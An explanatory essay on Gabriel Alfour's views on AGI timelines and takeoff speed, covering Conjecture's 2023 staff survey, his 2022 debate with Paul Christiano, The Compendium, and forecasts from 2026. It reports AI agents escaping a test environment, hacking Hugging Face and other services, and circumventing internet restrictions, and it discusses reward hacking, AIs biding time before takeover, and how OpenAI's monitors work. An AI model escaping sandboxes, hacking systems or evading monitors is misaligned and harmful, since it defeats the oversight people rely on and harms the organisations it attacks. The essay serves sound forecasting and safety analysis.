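# Gabriel Alfour's views on AGI timelines and the speed of AI progress

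## Alfour, Conjecture and its staff's 2023 forecasts

Gabriel Alfour is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. He and others in the field think companies may soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They also think artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such work, could follow quickly.

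Alfour came from outside AI research, with a background in theoretical computer science. Fresh out of university, he developed a programming language and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy, according to the biography published with his Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025). He had long expected AI to speed up technological progress, but after trying GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, he grew increasingly worried about catastrophe. He studied the field and joined EleutherAI, an online community that builds open-source AI, where he met Connor Leahy.

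In April 2022 Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black announced their company in a post that gave its purpose as scaling up research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act according to human values and intentions (Conjecture, 2022). The founders chose a for-profit structure, raised venture capital and kept complete control. They wrote "We default to short timelines" but did not give a year or a range. In the same sentence they subscribed to the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI systems keep gaining abilities as developers make them larger and train them on more data, and added that the first AGI would probably come from modern machine-learning methods. Anyone who holds both views has a reason to expect AGI early, because it would not require a new discovery, but the founders did not spell out that argument. The post does not distinguish Alfour's opinion from Leahy's or Black's.

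### Timelines and takeoff speeds

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or ASI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The two can vary independently. One person may expect AGI in 2028 and then fifteen years of gradual improvement before superintelligence, while another may expect no AGI until 2045 but superintelligence within a few months after that.

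Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of volunteer forecasters, has separate questions on when a "weakly general" AI will arrive and how long after that the first superintelligent AI will follow. In the second half of 2026, before a round of revisions in November, the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weakly general AI and 28 months for the gap. The forecasters were much less sure of the gap than of the date. The middle half of their distribution for the gap ran from about eight months to almost ten years.

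The gap is hard to forecast largely because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. If each improvement speeds up the next, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, and progress could be faster than any trend measured so far.

Most of Alfour's public statements concern takeoff. He told the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, that he had worried about technological acceleration before he worried about AI, and that he sees AI mostly as "a double accelerator". He thought automated AI research could make growth faster than exponential, producing "very, very sudden, sharp, spiky growth" that people cannot prevent. (Exponential growth doubles at fixed intervals, while in faster growth the intervals shrink.) To illustrate the danger, he described a graph over time of the blast radius of the biggest bomb that anyone can build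 for under a million dollars. At some point the radius covers the Earth, and it is not clear that any institution could stop someone from setting the bomb off. The bomb stands for any sufficiently destructive technology, including bioweapons.

Alfour complained in the same interview that governments take years or several election cycles to learn from their mistakes, which he considers much too slow. If the technology advances sharply within months, governments will fall behind whether that happens in 2030 or 2040.

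### The survey of April 2023

The closest evidence on AGI dates from the people around Alfour is a survey of Conjecture's employees, which Maris Sala ran in April 2023 and the company published the following month (Conjecture, 2023). Twenty-three people from across the teams responded. Eighteen answered the question about AGI, and one of the other five rejected its premise.

Sala took the definition of AGI from Metaculus to compare the staff with the site's forecasters. In the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, AGI means a single unified software system that meets a list of criteria, all of which at least some humans can meet. Because the system must be unified, a bundle of specialised programs would not count. One of the criteria is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges converse with the system through text, images and audio files.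 The judges are told to ask difficult questions, and the system must pass reliably.

Each respondent adjusted a probability curve on a screen, which produced a median year and a range around it. The medians ran from 2027 to 2035, with clusters at 2030 and 2035. The Metaculus community forecast at the time was 2031. Every respondent gave AGI at least a 25% chance of arriving by 2030. The upper quartiles, the years by which respondents gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving, varied much more, from 2029 to 2300, with a median of 2039. The 2300 figure may be an artifact of the method, since Sala suspected that people had concentrated on their medians and paid little attention to the edges of the curve.

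In the survey, employees also estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 70% and the mean was 59%. For the same outcomes from AI by any route, including deliberate misuse, the median was 80% and the mean was 71%. The means were lower because some employees gave much smaller figures, though nobody went below 10%.

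Conjecture presented these as probabilities of extinction, but the questions' wording also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but is permanently powerless. Neither question had a time limit, which was the respondents' main complaint. Sala guessed that they had roughly this century in mind. The answers also accounted for any benefit from safety work by Conjecture and others, without which Sala expected the numbers to be higher.

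The answers don't show Alfour's own timeline, because Conjecture published them without names and did not say whether the founders took part. The company's typical view is also hard to state, since the answers form two clusters five years apart and an average would match neither.

The survey is even weaker as evidence about AGI itself. Sala warned that the Metaculus forecast had probably anchored the respondents, meaning that they started from a number they knew and stayed close to it. If so, the agreement between the staff and Metaculus confirms very little. Selection is a bigger problem. Conjecture declared its short timelines in the same post that invited job applications, and someone who thought AGI was fifty years off had little reason to apply. A poll of its staff would therefore have produced early dates whether or not AGI was near. Similar answers from employees of a company with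 no such founding belief would have been much stronger evidence.

### How the numbers look in 2026

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates before a summit for people in that field. The median year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers lay between 2031 and 2036. That looks no earlier than what Conjecture's staff had said three years before, but the definition of AGI was different. Here it meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. Those roles include construction workers and barbers, so the definition requires capable robots as well as software. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

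The summit respondents are also a selected group, but they make a useful comparison because they share most of the Conjecture staff's concerns. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, while Conjecture's staff gave 80% for AI alone. The 2023 questions had no time limit, which may explain some of the difference, though probably not much if Sala was right about the century. Conjecture's employees were unusually pessimistic about the outcome, but their timelines were fairly ordinary.

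Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI has hardly changed. It was 2031 when Conjecture ran its survey and November 2030 in the second half of 2026, when the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Because more than three years had passed, the expected wait had roughly halved, from eight years to four.

Many people who follow the field closely moved their AGI forecasts earlier during 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) said his own forecast had moved about a year earlier, which he thought was fairly typical. He cited coding agents that had become useful sooner than he expected, the revenue of AI companies, and reports from Anthropic that its models were speeding up its own research. He still saw a real chance of slower progress lasting into the mid-2030s. He thought nobody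 knew how wide a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without human help, or how far training on tasks like coding, where a computer can check the answer, carries over to work where it cannot. He also thought a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold research back even after AI had replaced the researchers.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its dates most sharply. Its members forecast a series of milestones instead of one arrival date. One milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

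By August the AI Futures Project had a new way to estimate the date, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and, in the simplest version, assume that this quantity doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in the spring of 2028. The inputs are uncertain. For present uplift, Kokotajlo was weighing a study that had found a speed-up of at most 1.2 times, probably an underestimate, against a survey in which Anthropic employees reported an average of 4.

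Three months later the group revised its forecasts again in response to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. At that milestone a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Until then, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

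The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a later milestone still. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the group's members now put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%. In 2023, the earliest median anyone at Conjecture gave was 2027, for a milestone that is arguably easier to reach. The newer forecasts, however, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

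Other people changed their minds in the same weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whom Alfour had debated in 2022, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Tadepalli is one of them, although he had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He came to suspect that computing power for experiments explained part of Anthropic's acceleration. His main objection is that METR's evidence bears only on the automation of AI research, not on what happens afterward. To match top experts in every other field, an AI may need data from those fields, which faster AI research does not by itself supply. Someone who accepts this can agree that an automated AI researcher will arrive in 2027 and still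 expect superintelligence much later, so the remaining disagreement is about the takeoff rather than the timeline.

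## The 2022 debate with Paul Christiano on how fast AI would change

Alfour and Christiano argued about takeoff over Slack on 11 December 2022. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, and the discussion was part of a series that Conjecture held with people from other organisations in the field. The transcript, published as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, is Alfour's fullest early statement on how fast AI would change. He had included AGI timelines in a list of topics he sent beforehand, but the conversation never reached them, so he gave no date here either.

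Alfour said he was pessimistic because AI companies were in a race to the bottom, alignment was hard in ways that people are bad at dealing with, and the pace of the race left little time to get better.

He explained the difficulty by arguing that people handle big abstract concepts badly when they have little quantitative feedback. They struggle to agree about "intelligence" or "alignment", or to break them into smaller parts they can test. He compared this to psychology, sociology and philosophy. He also thought researchers were bad at predicting what he called phase shifts, the points at which an AI system starts to represent knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way. A safety method that works before such a shift may fail after it, and he did not expect the shifts to come early enough for anyone to study them.

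Christiano thought the feedback was much better than that. In reward hacking, a system earns high reward without doing what its designers intended. He thought researchers could almost certainly reproduce this in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy worked. If a safety method depends on understanding a model's internals, they can test that understanding on models that are not yet dangerous. He asked why a phase shift should arrive at about the same time as catastrophe, when models change how they represent information all the time.

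### A larger system outside the model

Alfour's answer, which he gave in pieces over the conversation, starts with an AI agent that developers train on harder and harder real-world tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for successful actions. The agent picks up heuristics, rules of thumb that help with many tasks. At some point it has enough of them to find new ones by itself, faster than before. Alfour's example was a model that searches the internet for teaching techniques and tries nine that fail before the tenth works.

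The agent can store what it finds in notes, tools or other parts of its surroundings instead of in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Alfour imagined an agent that keeps information in one place during training and switches to a better place once it is in use, without its developers noticing and perhaps without noticing itself. The training objective has much less influence on these heuristics, because they come from the agent's interactions with an environment that developers model poorly.

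As this goes on, more of the predicting and deciding happens outside the model. The model, its notes and its tools become a larger system with its own abilities, and nobody has aligned that system. The developers may have aligned the model itself well, and their instruments would show how it thinks about its tools, but the planning that kills people would be spread across the whole system.

Alfour compared this to human culture. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and he thought that language, writing, calculators and computers had each moved them further from that, as had the shift from tribes to states and markets. Those changes were slow because humans are slow. AI systems learn and interact with their environment faster, so he thought a similar drift could happen "very quickly". He called this point straightforward and did not estimate how long the drift would take.

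He applied the same idea to recursive self-improvement. His impression, which he admitted was a poor one, was that early discussions had mostly concerned hardware. He expected the "things on top" of the models to be the first to change and to start improving themselves. He did not say why, but his account suggests a reason. An agent can try a new method or rewrite a tool and use the result on its next attempt, while a better chip has to be designed and manufactured. A takeoff that begins in the tools would also give less warning, because nobody would have to build a factory first.

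### Christiano's objections

Christiano first objected that Alfour's thought experiment lacked a mechanism. In it, a supervising AI and its human colleagues can judge plans that reach up to a day ahead. A planning AI learns to avoid bad plans over that period, then gains the ability to plan years ahead and recommends a disastrous long-term plan, which the supervisors approve. Christiano said the step where the planner gains its new ability was unexplained. Whatever lets the planner look years ahead might do the same for the supervisor, and Alfour had not said why it would not.

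In the simplest version of Christiano's proposal, the planner and the supervisor are two parts of the same model and learn from the same data. Humans reward the planner for plans that look good to them after they have questioned the supervisor, and reward the supervisor for accurate answers. If the planner consults a calculator, the supervisor sees the result too. Alfour's example of an agent with a tenth teaching technique therefore doesn't create a gap between them, because the supervisor could use the same technique to understand the planner's proposals. Alfour also hadn't explained why better heuristics would leave the planner wanting to disempower humanity, and Christiano felt as if one step in the argument read "and then a miracle occurs".

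Alfour replied that the supervisor would be watching the wrong thing, because it reports what the model believes, and those beliefs matter less as the larger system grows around the model. Christiano called this buck-passing. According to Alfour's argument, the first AI is hard to align because it will build, or become part of, a second AI that it cannot align. If the second is hard to align only because of a third, the real difficulty is never explained.

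Alfour had a better answer, though he gave it only briefly. Christiano had suggested that developers could train their AI systems to be good at alignment by having them spend, say, 10% of their time on it. Alfour said he did not know how to schedule the training so that a system became useful for alignment before it became dangerous. This objection depends on which ability comes first, not on any later AI, so Christiano could not rule out the bad order by pointing to a regress.

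Christiano's other main objection was to the argument from speed. He asked Alfour to imagine people before the invention of writing who worry that writing will change what humans value. They could reasonably leave the problem to their descendants, who would have a long time to deal with it. Christiano expected the culture and tools of AI systems to develop much as human culture had, only significantly faster. By the time the drift became severe, AI systems would probably outnumber people, reason about the problem better and have far more evidence about it. "With ML systems both sides of the ledger are faster," he wrote, meaning the problem and the solution. (ML is machine learning.)

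Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful cultural change takes 1,000 years and that people need 500 years to learn to control it. If AI makes both a thousand times faster, the change takes one year and the remedy six months, so the remedy still arrives in time. Speed does harm only if some part of the remedy fails to keep up. Human institutions are an obvious candidate, and Alfour's later complaint that governments are slow would fit here, but Christiano expected AI systems to do much of the work.

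Christiano told Alfour that, besides showing speed, he would have to argue that AI systems will change much faster in ways they are trying to avoid, without getting similarly better at preventing those changes. Alfour replied, "Agreed, this is where I was going to go". But with about half an hour left, he proposed keeping the question for another conversation, and he never made the argument in this one.

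Christiano also conceded that the main alignment methods of the time, including training on human feedback and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), would not help with the risk Alfour described. He accepted that, in principle, an AI with only pencil and paper could deliberately disempower everyone without representing that plan anywhere inside itself. The two still disagreed about how soon such a problem would become severe and who would be around to solve it. They left several smaller questions unresolved, such as why nobody could study a phase shift in advance, because Christiano thought these were hard to settle before the main one.

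### Whether the agents of 2026 fit Alfour's forecast

Alfour made one testable prediction during the discussion. He said he would be "very surprised" if a generalist agent appeared that could successfully learn new things and interact with the real world, and yet nobody had pushed it into recursive self-improvement or a "sharp left turn" and killed everyone. (A sharp left turn is a sudden jump in ability after which existing alignment methods no longer work.) No such catastrophe has happened, so whether the prediction has held so far depends on whether such an agent exists yet.

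There is a good case that it does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that today's models operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Systems that can do this certainly interact with the real world. If Alfour had such systems in mind, events have contradicted him.

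A stricter reader could object that these agents do not really learn. Using a model does not normally change its weights, so an agent cannot use what it worked out on one job in the next unless it wrote the lesson down. OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If Alfour meant an agent that keeps acquiring skills without direction, as a capable new employee might, then no such agent exists yet and it is too early to judge his forecast.

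The stricter reading fits badly with Alfour's account, though. He expected the dangerous learning to happen outside the weights, so an agent that writes down what works and reads it later should count. His better defence is that he set no deadline. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so at least one company is building the kind of system he feared, although OpenAI adds that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue. But without a deadline, he could use the same defence however long the disaster failed to happen. The phrase "very surprised" suggests that he expected little time between a capable general agent and disaster. Agents that come close to his description are already in use, which counts somewhat against his confidence but is much weaker evidence about whether the mechanism could work later.

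### OpenAI's pauses

Christiano also predicted that concern would delay companies by three to six months if the risks looked significant but somewhat subtle. In his median bad case, he expected a delay of one to two years, and he thought institutional, political and social obstacles would make a longer one hard. Alfour agreed with these figures. He attributed much of the delay to the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, being worried about the risk.

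Alfour and Christiano disagreed about what evidence would make companies stop. Christiano wanted laboratory demonstrations in which an AI behaves well until it is clever enough to incapacitate a weak overseer. He thought these, together with tests showing that a real takeover was possible but unlikely, would persuade the leading companies. Alfour expected people to dismiss the demonstrations because they took place in a laboratory. He did not expect a failed takeover in the real world to settle the matter either, because an AI would wait until it was likely to succeed. Christiano also thought failed takeovers were unlikely, but he expected other failures that were prominent and similar enough to a takeover to matter.

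The July break-in at Hugging Face fits that last expectation fairly well. AI models intruded into other organisations' systems, though not in an attempted takeover, and the incident led to a slowdown. OpenAI immediately paused running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, the company disclosed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

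Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Engineers had used the time to harden the research environments and extend monitoring. The largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

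The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. An agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. In response, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In the same period, the company decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

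The pauses of two weeks and eleven days total 25 days, less than a third of the shortest delay Christiano had forecast. The comparison is rough because he was estimating the total delay that concern would produce, which is still growing, and because the 25 days leave out work that stayed on hold after the August pause ended. But the pauses stopped only some of the work at one company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. If one company stops for two weeks while its rivals carry on, the field may lose almost no time. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the companies might find it difficult to agree.

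So far, the delay is shorter than either man expected. Christiano was right that alarming evidence would make a leading company stop some of its work, and Alfour's account of a race helps explain why it did not stop for long.

The pauses also bear on the argument Alfour left unfinished. OpenAI's new monitoring resembles what Christiano had in mind in 2022, because AI does most of the work. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to human staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which would let the safeguards improve along with the models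 they guard.

In the summer of 2026, however, AI abilities outran OpenAI's means of managing them. The company had to stop training so that its safeguards could catch up, and people reviewed the suspended workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. The August announcement included new controls to isolate risky work from the internet, but about a month later an agent got past the company's internet restrictions. Alfour needed examples like this. But it covers a single company over a few months, and the company recovered within weeks each time, so it falls well short of the general claim he had agreed to defend.

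### Spending on alignment

Christiano predicted that alignment would receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%. He added that alignment spending is hard to tell apart from public relations spending after a small accident. He also thought the amount mattered less than whether the money produced useful research, because funders find it very hard to know which work is good. Christiano predicted that Alfour would look at the investments and say they were not real alignment, and Alfour agreed he probably would.

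OpenAI has published an estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the processing power used to run a model) of the work being monitored. That work is only part of the company's total compute. If it took up a quarter of the total, monitoring would use the equivalent of about 5%, on the border between Alfour's and Christiano's ranges. If it took up a tenth, monitoring would use 2%, which is inside Alfour's range and below Christiano's. OpenAI does not say what share of its compute is monitored, and it lists monitoring and alignment as separate safeguards, so even an exact percentage would not settle whether Alfour or Christiano was right.

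## The Compendium's case that AGI is close and superintelligence would follow

*The Compendium*, written in 2024 by Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi, argued that companies were close to building AGI, that superintelligence would quickly follow, and that humanity was not ready for either. All five put their names to the whole document, so it does not show which claims began with Alfour. They wrote it for readers with no knowledge of AI and promised to revise it as they learned more.

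In the debate with Christiano, Alfour had started from a capable agent and argued about what would happen next. In The Compendium, he and his co-authors also argued that AGI was near, though their summary gives no year or range for its arrival. They wrote that AI progress was "rapidly converging on building AGI" and that they suspected there was too little time to make it safe. In a passage on alignment, they thought an ASI "about as smart as humanity" could pass every human scientific frontier "on the order of weeks or months". That estimate assumes an AI that already matches humanity as a whole. In their summary, they described the earlier step, from AGI to superintelligence, as happening "quickly".

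Their argument about time has five steps:

1. AI abilities are growing fast, and AI systems are passing human benchmarks at an unprecedented pace.
2. Resources limit this progress, not insights, so more money and computing power will bring further gains.
3. Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence that could reveal a barrier short of AGI, so the observed trend is the best available guide.
4. Once an AI can do every task that a human can do on a computer, it can do AI research.
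5. AI systems doing that research would improve AI faster than people can, and AGI would soon become ASI.

The Compendium introduces AGI as an AI whose intelligence exceeds that of humans, but its argument relies on the more practical test in the fourth step. Even that test may be stricter than the argument needs, since an AI could take over AI research while still doing badly at tax law or film editing. The feedback would then start before AGI arrived.

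### Money, computing power and missing ideas

If only resources limit AI progress, a company can get closer to AGI by spending more, without waiting for a discovery. Some of the figures behind this claim were wrong. A footnote compared the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 with the $20 for which anyone could now train a version of it. A reader commenting on Leahy and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the $20 version was a much smaller model, with 124 million weights instead of 1.5 billion. Reproducing the large one would cost about $250. Leahy and colleagues agreed that they had mixed up the sizes and said they would correct the error, but they thought their point still held.

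According to figures Willison (2026) published in January, training a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests now costs about $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The authors had elsewhere cited an estimate by the investor Paul Graham that the cost of a given performance fell 100-fold in each of two successive years. One reader calculated that at that rate, if GPT-4 had originally cost $100 million, it would cost $10,000 by March 2025, and doubted it.

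*The Compendium* named electricity as the most likely obstacle to further growth, but understated the problem. It said that a data centre could use as much electricity as 1,000 average American households. A reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws as much power as about 121,000 households, and suggested that the authors had confused a data centre's needs with the energy used to train one model. The authors promised to check the figures and, if necessary, the reasoning. The mistake probably does not change their conclusion. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older estimate, also identified power as the first constraint, but still found that companies could probably train models with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by 2030, as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2.

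A more serious objection would hold even if chips and electricity were unlimited. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue on LessWrong, Tsvi argued that AGI was not extremely likely within ten years. By Tsvi's account, the other participant, Abram, gave roughly a 50% chance that a general intelligence would be improving itself rapidly and without limit by 2029. Abram admitted that his median estimate moved between single-digit years and decades depending on whom he had last talked to.

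Tsvi thought that people who expect AGI soon see AI managing more tasks and infer that it will soon manage truly novel ones. He asked what justified this inference. He thought language models mostly take over ideas that people have already had, whereas a child works out for itself what a chair is and then attaches the word to the idea. He also thought a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. In his view, evolution found these through an enormous search with rich feedback, and human researchers have only a few of them. As evidence he pointed out that models did poorly on novel problems, needed far more data than people do, and failed at things that any human with their knowledge could have done.

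Abram started from the trend that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil, GPT-4 like an undergraduate, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, like a graduate student. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from what humans have written. Abram accepted that this defeated his argument as it stood.

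His better argument concerned training methods. A model that only imitates text can do at most what people can write down in large amounts. If people also rate its answers, the limit rises to what they can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raises the limit again, because the model can try many lines of reasoning and learn from those that succeed. Abram said companies had made both changes within four years, the first with ChatGPT in 2022 and the second with the reasoning models of 2024, and he expected more.

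If Abram is right, *The Compendium* gives a poor reason for a conclusion that may still be true. Those training methods were insights, so AGI could be close only if researchers keep finding such ideas in time, and the rate of new ideas is harder to extrapolate than spending.

Mateusz, who had attended an earlier live debate between the two, objected that other weaknesses might remain even after every known one is fixed. Abram answered that researchers who want more capable AI can fail as often as they like and try again. They also don't have to fix everything, since an AI with strange gaps might still be good enough at AI research to find the missing ideas itself. He also doubted that AI fundamentally needs huge amounts of data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers had trained models to about GPT-2's level on roughly as much language as a person learns from.

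### Abilities in 2026

Some of the weaknesses that Tsvi and Abram agreed on have since shrunk. When Abram asked a model to prove a new theorem, it would typically produce a plausible proof with a basic error, usually assuming the conclusion. Since then, the startup Physical Superintelligence has used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones and had been open since 2008. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, with the proof assistant Lean checking the steps.

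This is hard to describe as copying, and the general claim that AI does badly on novel problems no longer holds in mathematics. Tsvi could still argue that the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had supplied the concepts, and that a proof checker gives exact feedback that most work lacks.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to the Compendium's test of AGI because it covers many kinds of computer work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same comparison.

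The Compendium asked readers in 2024 to trust the trend, and a sixteenfold rise in about a year supports that argument. However, the agents still fail on most of the projects, and freelance clients have already decided what they want, which an employee often has to work out.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and now doubles every four. That raises annual growth from a factor of about 3.3 to a factor of 8. By extending such trends, 80,000 Hours projects a digital worker that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. *The Compendium* defines AGI more strictly, as AI that can do every task a human can do on a computer. On trends alone, AGI by that definition might take somewhat longer, unless automated research brings it forward.

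### Fast progress and runaway progress

Several other writers think automated research could speed up progress enormously. 80,000 Hours suggests that a feedback loop might produce three to five years of progress in under a year, which could take AI from just short of AGI to far beyond it in a few months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from March 2025, argues more broadly that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. One LessWrong reader thought *The Compendium* assumed a sudden jump soon after AGI, which he considered possible but very uncertain.

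AI progress would run away only if AI sped up research faster than research got harder. Suppose that AI takes a year to double in ability, and that each doubling also makes AI research twice as fast. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If it takes one and a half times as much, the second doubling takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process first. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. The Compendium's summary contains no estimate of how quickly research gets harder, and without one its fifth step does not follow from its fourth.

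Research also depends on experiments, which need computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* presents this as the best objection to the idea that better algorithms alone could take AI from human level to superintelligence in months or years. For example, if experiments take up 30% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes only 3.3 times sooner. Better researchers might reduce that 30% by getting the same answer from smaller experiments, but having many AI researchers share the same computers would not be enough to overcome the bottleneck.

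*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* goes further and accepts that AI may begin recursive self-improvement (RSI) without a quick takeoff. On this account, systems based on language models learn slowly because they have to build the next model in order to learn. Growth in computing power slows after about 2032, and the self-improvement loop becomes a thousand times faster only after an enormous expansion of industry, by about 2050. The argument gives an upper limit for the delay, so a faster takeoff remains possible.

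There is plenty of evidence that AI is now helping to build AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. But usage is a cost and a poor guide to results. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply usage by about 4,000, while METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had reached about twice its historical rate.

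Experiments on automated research show more clearly what AI can and cannot yet do. At Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that the agents succeeded, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

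In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE* (2026), a test of whether models can judge research. It contains 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it.

So AI can do good research when success can be measured numerically. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like that, because a developer can see whether a new model scores higher or costs less to train. An AI with poor judgement can also compensate by trying more ideas, as Abram's argument about retries suggests. But each attempt uses computing power, so poor judgement matters most when computing power is scarce.

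The nearest thing to evidence of runaway self-improvement is that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles every four months, down from seven. The speedup began around 2024, when AI contributed much less to its own development than it does now, so new training methods and higher spending probably explain most of it. A further speedup now, without a matching rise in spending, would be much better evidence for the Compendium's view.

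### Competition and the time left for alignment

The Compendium says companies are racing to build AGI because they believe that whoever builds it first will gain extreme power. If resources set the pace, the money the race attracts brings AGI closer. In 2024, The Compendium said that Big Tech was backing the companies and that nations soon would. In an undated version of the front page, Leahy and colleagues describe nation states as already "getting roped in". The Compendium also accuses the companies of cutting corners on safety and undermining regulation, which would leave less time for alignment whenever AGI arrives.

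The Compendium called the barrier to entry low and falling. A reader replied that this is true only of abilities others have already reached, such as GPT-2's, while staying at the frontier costs more and more. The reader also thought the riskiest time is when an AI first reaches a given level, because nobody has experience managing it. If the reader is right about cost, a few rich companies determine how soon AGI arrives, and cheap imitators have little influence on the date.

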